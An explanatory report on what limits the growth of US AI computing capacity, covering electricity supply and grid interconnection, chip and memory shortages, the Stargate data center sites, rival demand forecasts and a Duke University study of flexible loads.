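# What limits AI computing capacity in the United States: electricity, investment and unstable policy

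## How AI computing capacity is built and powered

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it is in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips and the cabling, cooling and electrical equipment the chips need. The industry usually measures the size of an AI data center by the electric power it can draw, commonly in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The largest American sites passed 1 GW in 2026. How much more capacity the United States can add, and how soon, depends on electricity supply, lenders and investors, government rules, and decisions that private companies make independently.

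### From empty land to running chips

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, follows the usual sequence. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, builds the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates the size and progress of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

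Developers look for power before almost anything else. Distance from users hardly matters, because a signal covers the 10,000 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The Abilene site covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI put its cost at $32 billion, including computing equipment.

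A data center normally gets electricity by applying to the local utility, which studies the request and builds the lines and substations needed. By 2024 this had become slow, and in Northern Virginia the wait had grown from two years to as much as seven, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects. Crusoe applied instead for a Texas permit to build a 360 MW gas plant on the site, and the state approved it six days later. Construction of the first two buildings began in September 2024. Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative gas turbines, which are adapted jet engines, that December and 19 more the following June. Utilities favor large combined-cycle turbines, which get more electricity from the same fuel by using waste heat to make steam, but the wait for one had grown to as much as seven years.

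Workers then install the equipment inside the shell. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and fans alone can't remove that much heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to water, and equipment outside the building releases the heat to the air. Diesel generators usually provide backup power during outages. Epoch AI allows about 150 days for this work, from finished roof to first operation.

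The first two Abilene buildings were running 12 months after construction began, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. Faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, and the third and fourth buildings, due in March 2026, were still not running in June. But by late November, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene held the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing), about what it had projected for the whole eight-building campus. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW.

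Building an on-site power plant isn't always faster than connecting to the grid. At about the time Crusoe started in Abilene, Amazon began building a grid-powered campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amazon finished the first 500 MW by June 2025, and the site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that by Cleanview's count. This is only one pair of sites, and grid power isn't a quick option for developers whose local utility can't supply it for years.

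### Power, energy and the several sizes of one site

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year, or 8,760 hours. Grid planners worry mainly about power, because supply has to match demand even in the worst hour of the year. Fuel use and emissions depend on energy use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that all US data centers, for AI and everything else, used 192 TWh in 2024. That was 4.7% of the country's electricity, or an average of about 22 GW.

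A single site also has several sizes, depending on where one measures. Epoch AI starts from the GPUs and multiplies their power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other computing gear outside the servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

So a GPU that draws 1,000 watts needs about 2,440 watts supplied to the site, and GPUs account for about 40% of a data center's power. The last of the three factors is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by the power of the computing equipment, or IT power. A PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. Smith and colleagues define PUE by energy use, while Epoch AI calculates it at peak operation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default PUE of about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. Hyperscalers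 are the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that build at the largest scale.

These distinctions explain many conflicting headlines. The developer of Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, lists its capacity as 1.4 GW, counting only IT power, while Epoch AI estimates about 2 GW for the whole facility. The developer's request to a utility will normally be higher still because it includes a design margin. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of facility capacity, since some equipment is idle or down for maintenance. A site with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 therefore has 1.4 GW of facility power, draws 0.84–1.12 GW on average, and uses roughly 7–10 TWh a year.

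### Who decides what

No single body approves an AI data center. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much computing they want and from whom. Hyperscalers, which run data centers on a very large scale, build for themselves and for these AI companies. They control more than half of data center capacity, according to Columbia Business School. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. One, Nebius, is building a site in New Jersey for Microsoft. Specialist developers such as Crusoe and Vantage construct many of the buildings.

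A utility owns the local wires and, in many states, the power plants. It also handles requests from new customers. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking data center requests after demand overwhelmed it. A grid operator runs the transmission network and power market of a whole region but doesn't own the plants or the lines. PJM does this across 13 states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, so PJM needs its approval for market rules. ERCOT's grid lies within one state, so FERC mostly does not regulate it.

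State utility commissions set retail rates and decide which utility investments customers must pay for, so they have much of the say over who pays to serve a data center. State environmental agencies issue air permits for on-site plants. Counties, cities and townships control zoning.

The rules for data centers, and the institutions that set them, differ a good deal from state to state. *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two largest markets, Virginia and Texas. In Virginia, the utility Dominion plans new supply, the grid operator PJM manages reliability obligations, and state lawmakers control the tax exemptions that helped attract data centers. The governor vetoed a 2025 bill that would have set statewide standards, including land use reviews, and local governments continued to consider tighter rules of their own. Texas attracted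 developers with fast grid connections and light regulation, but its legislature has since begun to add requirements for large electricity customers.

### How long each part takes

New gas turbines have lead times of five to seven years, and renewable projects are the fastest way to add capacity to the grid, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), a model of how data centers affect electricity prices. Smaller gas units can arrive much sooner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

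| Part | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: racks, cooling and networking installed | About 150 days after the roof is finished | Epoch AI |
| Buildings: start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Large gas plant | 5 to 7 years' wait for a new turbine | Crosier and colleagues |
| Small on-site gas units | As little as 4 months, data center included | Ostrovsky |
| Solar with batteries | About 1 to 2 years of construction, plus permits and grid connection | Rule of thumb |
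| Major transmission line | Around 10 years, much of it for routes and permits | Rule of thumb |

The chip row excludes the wait for delivery, which depends on a buyer's place in the manufacturer's order book. Much of this work can happen at once, so the slowest part sets the opening date. A developer who breaks ground today can have a gigawatt of buildings ready well before a large gas turbine ordered the same day arrives, and long before a new transmission line is finished. Developers pay for jet engines and truck-mounted turbines because of this gap.

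### The scale in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It counted the chips sold by the five largest makers, multiplied by each chip's maximum rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to account for everything around the chip. This assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, so the result is an estimate of capacity and probably overestimates it.

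Epoch AI's *AI data centers* provides a newer count, based on buildings. In late November 2026 it tracked 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, when it tracked 86, it estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute. Together, these figures suggest a world total of around 40 GW or a little more. This estimate is crude because the counts come from different months and older chips need more power for the same computing.

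The United States has most of the large sites, with 15 of those tracked in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Its share of AI computing capacity is usually given as about 75%, against 15% for China. Those figures come from an Epoch AI dataset, summarized by Human Progress, that runs only to 2025 and covers perhaps 10–20% of world capacity, so it is safer to say that the United States has a clear majority than to rely on the exact percentage. Estimates of the American total have also varied widely. In a November 2025 explainer, Epoch AI put the power use of US AI data centers at only about 5 GW, far less than three quarters of 30 GW, and the difference between capacity and actual use can't explain the whole gap.

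Growth is easier to track at the largest sites. According to Cleanview, big technology companies typically built 50 MW data centers over the previous decade. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, power grows by a factor of 2.3 in a year and computing capacity by a factor of 3.3. Computing capacity per unit of power therefore grows by a factor of about 1.4, which agrees with the 40% yearly gain in the energy efficiency of AI hardware reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

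In early November 2026, New Carlisle held the power record at 1,037 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), first at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain. If the trend continued from there, the record would pass 4 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW. The list includes only projects under construction, and the biggest sites have gone from bare land to first operation in under two years, so a larger site could still appear by then if work on it started very soon.

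### The Stargate sites

Epoch AI's April 2026 survey counted seven Stargate sites with over 9 GW of planned facility power. Only the Abilene site was running. In June, contractors formally broke ground on a $16 billion campus in Michigan (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*), although satellite images had shown foundation work there in April. In November, Texas issued a permit for 620 gas engines at the Shackelford County site, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The New Mexico entry below draws on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), and the entries dated April come from the survey.

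| Site | Developer | Main power source | Planned facility power | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | On-site gas and grid | 1.2 GW | 824 MW of IT power in place, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | On-site gas engines | 2 GW | Under construction; permit for 2,582 MW of engines, November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | On-site fuel cells running on gas | 2.2 GW | Under construction, September 2026; completion projected for late 2028 |
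| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Mostly new generation and storage built by SB Energy | 1.2 GW | First building framed and partly roofed, April 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 70% solar, wind and batteries | 1.3 GW | Foundation work, April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Grid (DTE Energy), with batteries | 1.4 GW | Ground broken, June 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Probably grid | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, April 2026 |

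OpenAI has since committed to a campus bigger than all seven combined. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own and operate the campus and plans to supply it with a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The 10 GW in the article's title refers to new energy infrastructure. The first 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to run through 2032.

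## Whether electricity limits how much computing can be added

A data center needs chips, a building with power, money to pay for both, and permission to operate. Measure each of these in gigawatts, and the computing capacity a country can add in a year is roughly the smallest of the four:

computing added = min(chips, powered sites, money, permission)

Suppose that in one year chipmakers deliver enough chips to use 12 GW, developers finish powered sites for 10 GW, investors will fund 15 GW, and governments permit 11 GW. The country adds 10 GW. Powered sites are the binding constraint, meaning the limit that has to rise before the total can. If utilities could power another 5 GW of sites, the total would rise by only 1 GW, to the 11 GW that governments permit. Looser permitting would add only 1 GW more, because there are chips for only 12 GW. This hypothetical shows how executives can name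 different bottlenecks a few months apart and all be right.

The model leaves some things out. Chips that arrive before their building is ready can be stored until the next year, and money can raise the other limits if there is time. The limits also affect one another. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Companies also differ in which limit they report. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their binding constraint had moved from power to chips.

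### From a gigawatt to a training run

An H100 chip has a rated power of 700 watts. Adding its share of the server, network and cooling brings that to about 1,310 watts, or 131 MW for 100,000 chips. One gigawatt therefore runs:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,310 ≈ 760,000 H100s

This allows little for overhead. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, put xAI's first cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis at about 150 MW. Epoch AI's usual multipliers give 171 MW. At those rates a gigawatt runs about 670,000 or 590,000 chips, so the results below could be too high by as much as a third.

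Training a model means performing a very large number of small arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision commonly used for training, and big training runs get perhaps 40% of that in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a gigawatt of H100s performs:

760,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, by EPRI's count. A gigawatt could do that work six or seven times over in 100 days.

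The B200, the Nvidia Blackwell chip that OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, draws 1,000 watts and does 2.27 times as many operations per second as an H100. If the overhead grows in proportion, each B200 needs about 1,870 watts, so a gigawatt runs only 530,000 of them. Over 100 days they perform about 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations, 60% more than H100s would with the same power. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips should do better still.

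EPRI takes the 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency from just nine widely used chips, and a broader set of 47 gives 26%. At 40%, an operator who refilled a site with new chips after two years would get almost twice the computing from the same power supply. But demand for computing has grown much faster than that. EPRI divides the yearly growth in training computation (a factor of 4) by the growth in the length of training runs (1.26) and in efficiency (1.4):

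4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

The power needed for the largest training runs more than doubles each year. Longer runs have slowed this growth by spreading the same work over more days, but many now last more than 100 days and companies don't want to wait much longer for a model. EPRI expects durations to grow by only 10–20% a year from here, which would make power demand rise faster. More efficient chips may not reduce electricity use either, because a company that is short of power will probably use the same amount and do more computing with it.

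### Price and availability

At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 that needs 1.31 kilowatts uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour. If the chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, an assumed but realistic range, electricity costs 3–5% of the rent. The owner would therefore lose much less by paying double for power, which adds another 9 cents an hour, than by having no power and losing all the rent.

Power looks somewhat more important as a share of costs. The Dutch bank Rabobank puts it at 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data center. Rabobank also estimates that on-site power costs $100–165 per megawatt-hour, against $90–95 from the grid. Even the widest gap between those ranges adds only about 10 cents an hour per H100, so developers will pay it to avoid a long wait.

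### What the forecasts count

Forecasts of data center demand often seem to disagree by a factor of two or more, and much of the difference comes from what they count. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power capacity of AI data centers in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report projected the energy use of all US data centers, based on equipment shipments and how heavily operators use the equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, covers the whole world. Its November 2026 outlook appears in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives a fourth figure, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

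| Forecaster | What it covers | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI with Epoch AI | US AI data centers | Chip deliveries, company spending, data center records | 5 GW in 2025, over 50 GW in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | All US data centers | Equipment shipments and use | 176 TWh in 2023, 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| IEA, November 2026 | All data centers worldwide | Current government policies and supply bottlenecks | 485 TWh in 2025, 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
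| SemiAnalysis | All US data centers | Projects in development | Over 80 GW in 2030 |

Lawrence Berkeley's range for 2028 works out to an average draw of 37–66 GW. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that total US electricity demand will grow nearly 2% a year, with data centers accounting for about half of the increase. From a base of roughly 4,100 TWh, data centers would use about 200 TWh more by 2030, or 23 GW on average. EPRI forecasts more than 45 GW of additional capacity. At the usual 60–80% average use, 45 GW of capacity draws 27–36 GW, which removes most of the apparent gap between the IEA and EPRI forecasts.

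The remaining difference between the EPRI and IEA forecasts comes from how they treat supply. EPRI extends past trends and doesn't model in detail whether the power can be supplied, while the IEA allows for shortages. The IEA's 2026 special report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected 950 TWh worldwide in 2030, close to the agency's figure from a year earlier, even though investment had boomed in between. The IEA explained that bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely. Citing its moderate forecast as evidence that supply will be adequate would therefore be circular.

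EPRI's starting point of 5 GW looks too low compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of world capacity. CSIS says SemiAnalysis's 80 GW could use over 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running at full power all year uses only 701 TWh. The CSIS figure is possible only if the 80 GW excludes cooling and other overhead and the computers are almost never idle.

### Whether companies can buy their way out

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its main evidence is that developers care far more about how soon they can get electricity at a chosen site than about the price of power or access to land. For example, xAI rented truck-mounted gas generators in Memphis although they cost much more to run than a large power plant. CSIS also argued in 2025 that hyperscalers couldn't power the chips they already had. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's chief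 executive said much the same about chips in the company's inventory.

Grid planners credit each power plant only with the capacity they can rely on when demand peaks. The grid operator PJM credits nuclear plants with 95% of their rated capacity, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. If a gigawatt of solar replaces a gigawatt of coal, rated capacity stays the same but dependable capacity falls by 0.71 GW. US rated capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but when CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that dependable capacity had stagnated and may have fallen. CSIS acknowledges that this method is rough because each region has its own percentages. It concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

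A later paper, CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, goes further and states that power supply, not silicon, limits how much AI computing can be added. Its "law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. That is a sensible way to think about a power shortage, but it doesn't show that there is one. The paper's most direct evidence is a statement by ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, that energy use could limit training. The paper doesn't compare the supply of power with the supply of chips.

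US power supply barely grew for decades, but Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) points out that real electricity prices were also flat, which suggests that Americans didn't want much more power. Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need 30–80 GW by 2030 and also tested its argument against a higher figure, 100 GW. Supplying 100 GW, about 10% of the country's peak capacity, would require growth of 2–3% a year, a rate the United States last reached around the 1980s.

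Epoch AI then adds up the possible sources of power. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers of gas turbines, plan to produce over 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030. Solar installation at the 2024 pace would add another 200 GW, which Epoch AI counts as 40 GW because the sun doesn't always shine. It also cites a study that found room for 76 GW of new demand if data centers cut back slightly at peak times. Epoch AI argues that companies that can afford the chips can also pay extra for electricity, because the chips in a frontier data center cost about ten times as much as the power. It concludes that power shortages will delay construction by months rather than years.

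The economic argument is strong, but the estimate of available power leaves less margin than it appears to. The turbine makers sell worldwide, and US customers provided 20–40% of their revenue. If the same share of the 200 GW stayed in the United States, that would be 40–80 GW, of which planners would count about 80%, or 32–64 GW. Adding the solar capacity gives 72–104 GW. Including Mitsubishi Heavy and smaller manufacturers would raise the total, but the estimate also assumes that AI data centers get every turbine and solar panel available in the United States, while the IEA expects about half of demand growth to come from other customers. Epoch AI says it doesn't know what share of turbine orders is for AI. To reach 100 GW, AI companies would have to outbid many other buyers or make flexible demand work at a scale nobody has tried.

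CSIS sees xAI's generators as a sign of how scarce power is, while Epoch AI sees them as evidence that a determined company can get it anyway. But what works for one company may not work for all of them. A developer who pays extra to move to the front of the turbine queue pushes someone else back, and total supply grows only when manufacturers expand. The IEA also found that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the demand it serves, and it doubts that such plants are a faster way to power data centers at scale.

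The disagreement over spare capacity is partly about which hours matter. CSIS looks at the hours of highest demand, when there is little to spare, while Epoch AI looks at the rest of the year, when there is plenty. Epoch AI hasn't changed its general view. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote for Epoch AI that US supply would "probably" keep up, but also noted that grid connections had held AI companies back.

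### Chip supply as the rival limit

In 2026 many American companies couldn't get enough chips, a problem Epoch AI's essay didn't cover. CNAS judged in May that power had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 but that chip production was becoming the tightest one. The main problem is at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. He has also said that the bottleneck is TSMC's wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips, and not power. Utilization of TSMC's most heavily used production line for AI chips rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year, partly because the company delayed maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

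Memory is also in short supply. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips and takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Repeated gluts drove out all but three large manufacturers, and those three cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. New chip factories usually take two to four years to build, so those cuts still limit production. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

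CNAS points out that H100s rented for more in 2026 than several years earlier, although newer chips normally push rents down. That shows a shortage of working computers, which could come from a lack of either chips or powered buildings. TSMC's refusals are better evidence of a chip shortage, because they concern chips that it had not yet made. Both think tanks also favor policies that fit their diagnoses. CNAS wants fewer chips to go to China, and CSIS wants faster permitting for energy projects.

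Another reason to think extra chips are harder to buy than extra power is that AI companies have less room to outbid other industries for them. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, so there is little left for them to take from other industries. By contrast, all US data centers together use only about 5% of the country's electricity. A utility can't cut off its other customers to serve a higher bidder, but AI companies can still compete for turbines, batteries and new power plants.

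Computing capacity has kept growing despite chip shortages. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. If those chips were as efficient as a B200, they would need about 1.6 GW, more power than the largest AI data center had in November. Demand for chips still exceeded supply in late November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

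CSIS's ranking therefore fits 2024 and 2025 better than it fits the country as a whole in 2026. Power is still the tightest limit for some companies and in some places, including Northern Virginia. But the evidence on chips doesn't prove that Epoch AI is right about power, because when chips are the tightest of the four limits, it is hard to tell how close the next one is. If TSMC had been able to make three times as many wafers, as its customers wanted, there might well have been too little power to run the chips.

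Whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit could become clearer fairly soon. TSMC said in April 2026 that chip supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. SK Hynix, one of the three memory makers, thinks it could last until 2030. A large gas turbine ordered now would probably arrive after 2030, so a developer has to commit to a power supply years before knowing which will be scarcer when the turbine starts running.

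### Training across several sites

The largest training runs pose a separate problem because developers have usually done each one at a single site. EPRI projects that a single run will need over 4 GW by 2030, and Ostrovsky suggests 10 GW if trends continue. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW.

Developers could instead train one model across several connected data centers. At each training step, the model processes a large batch of data, and the computers calculate how to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the simplest way to divide this work is to give each site a full copy of the model and part of the batch. Each site calculates its own adjustments, the sites combine them over fiber-optic cable, and every copy gets the same update before the next step begins.

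The volume of data is a bigger obstacle than distance. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometers through fiber. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of adjustments per step, and sending them once over a link that carries 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds. That hardly matters if a step takes a minute, but if it takes two seconds, the chips spend much of their time waiting unless engineers can compress the data or overlap the transfer with other work.

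Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer draw smaller amounts of power from several utilities when none of them could supply the whole run. Companies have already synchronized training across data centers 15–50 miles apart, according to EPRI. Epoch AI has analyzed a hypothetical 10 GW training run on about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A split run still needs about the same total power, plus a little for the network. Splitting training also doesn't help with the computing that answers users' requests, which operators can already spread over as many sites as they like.

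## Connecting a data center to the grid

Spreading computing over several sites makes each request for power smaller, but every site that uses the grid still has to go through interconnection. In this process, engineers study a new customer or power plant, work out what the grid needs to handle it, and physically connect it. Customers and power plants wait in separate queues, so a data center's connection can be ready while the plant meant to supply it is still waiting for a study, or the other way around.

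### The steps for a large load

Planners call a data center a large load, meaning a single customer that asks for tens of megawatts or more. *Planning for Large Loads in New England* (McBride, 2026) describes three phases for connecting one. The developer first asks the local utility informally whether a site is feasible, then files an application and signs a study agreement, and finally commits to construction and starts paying for it. The data center is usually the utility's customer, and the utility arranges transmission service on its behalf.

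The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which operates the grid in much of the central United States, charges applicants a $10,000 fee and takes a $100,000 deposit for its main study, plus $200,000 if the project needs a detailed electrical simulation, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). These sums discourage casual requests, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a campus and won't stop a well-funded developer from applying in several places at once.

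Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would carry more than its rating, whether voltage would stay within limits, and whether the system would remain stable after a fault. Data centers need extra checks because they can switch to backup power during a disturbance, and the sudden loss of so much demand can destabilize the grid. In November 2026 PJM proposed rules on when data centers must stay connected, citing an incident that July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

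The study lists the necessary upgrades, which might be one transformer or a long transmission line, and estimates their costs. If the developer goes ahead, the parties sign an agreement on who builds and pays for what, and the utility orders equipment and starts work. The utility may energize the site in stages. xAI's Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, according to the Works in Progress essay *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

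FERC wants grid operators to finish load studies in 60 to 90 days, the lawyers Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*. But if the required upgrades include a major transmission line, the developer may still wait around ten years.

### The steps for a power plant

A power plant goes through similar steps, except that its developer usually applies to the grid operator. Most operators now study plants in clusters. ISO New England, for example, models a group of proposed plants together and estimates each one's share of the upgrade costs. Some developers drop out when they see their estimates, and the operator may then have to study the remaining plants again. A final study determines what equipment and construction each project needs.

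Studying plants in clusters is an improvement on studying them one at a time. Under the older method, each study's results depended on plants ahead in the queue paying for certain upgrades, so if one withdrew, the plants behind it needed new studies. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was already operating. This kind of disruption is normal because developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000.

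Several grid operators now offer faster reviews of connection requests from selected power plants. PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). SPP had 36 fast-track requests totaling about 13.3 GW by July 2026 (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). SPP also has a separate process for a plant that will serve only a particular large load no more than two substations away. Such a plant puts less strain on the wider network, so it needs less study.

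### How long each queue takes

The median power plant waited 55 months for interconnection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005, according to Works in Progress. Agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months from request to signature. That leaves very roughly a year and a half for construction, although the two medians describe different groups of plants. In a survey, power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay.

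PJM has the slowest queue of the US grids, and some renewable projects there have waited five years or more. PJM estimates that the study process alone takes about two years. ERCOT, in Texas, has the fastest queue, mainly because it connects plants before all the grid upgrades are finished and restricts their output when lines are full. Other grid operators offer a similar option, but developers choose firm service, which is slower, for 87% of the capacity they propose, because plants without it can't earn payments for being available at peak times.

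Waits for large loads are harder to compare because utilities handle most requests themselves and publish little about them. In Northern Virginia, an extreme case, the wait had reached as much as seven years by 2024. New England had only two large loads in formal study in May 2026, totaling at most 285 MW, according to ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026). In Texas, data centers seeking connection in October 2025 totaled 143.5 GW, well above ERCOT's record demand of 85.9 GW.

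### Why studies assume the worst hour

A customer with firm service has the right to its full power at any hour. Planners can't count on it to use less on the hottest afternoon of the year, so they add the whole request to peak demand and normally assume that an important line or power plant is already out of service. A data center uses 60–80% of its capacity on average, but that average is a poor guide to its use during a heat wave, when cooling equipment works hardest.

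Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and carries 900 MW at its yearly peak. A 300 MW data center would raise that peak to 1,200 MW, so the study would show that a bigger line is needed. But the flow might exceed 1,000 MW for only 60 hours a year. If the data center agreed to cut its use by up to 200 MW in those hours, it could connect without waiting for the new line. Under this kind of agreement, called non-firm service, the customer gets power sooner and the grid operator can cut that power when the grid is short of capacity.

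### The Duke University study

Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the whole country could serve on such terms in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal within their areas and together cover about 95% of US peak demand. They treated each area's highest past demand in summer and in winter as the most its system could serve. Then they added the same new load to every hour and calculated how much of it they would have to cut to stay under those limits:

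share cut = Σ max(0, existing demand + new load − limit) ÷ (new load × hours)

They raised the new load until the share cut reached a chosen level.

| Share of yearly use cut | New load the system could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Epoch AI used the 76 GW in the first row to argue that power shortages would cause only short delays. In the second row, 0.5% of yearly use equals about 44 hours at full power. The cuts are spread over 177 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the new load.

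The study measures spare capacity in each area's total supply, but not on its power lines. A region can have plenty of spare power while the substation near a proposed site has none. The study also assumes that a system able to meet its past peak can do so again, although old plants retire and other customers' demand grows. It does not model plant outages or how quickly plants can change their output. Plants usually close for maintenance in mild months, and a large constant load would use some of the spare capacity that makes this possible. The study also leaves out imports from neighboring areas and new plants, which would raise its estimate.

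Only about 18 GW of the 98 GW is in PJM, where planners expect data centers to add 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Even if every new data center in PJM were flexible and transmission lines imposed no limits, the region would still need new supply. The national total is best read as a generous estimate of how much new demand the grid could serve through flexibility.

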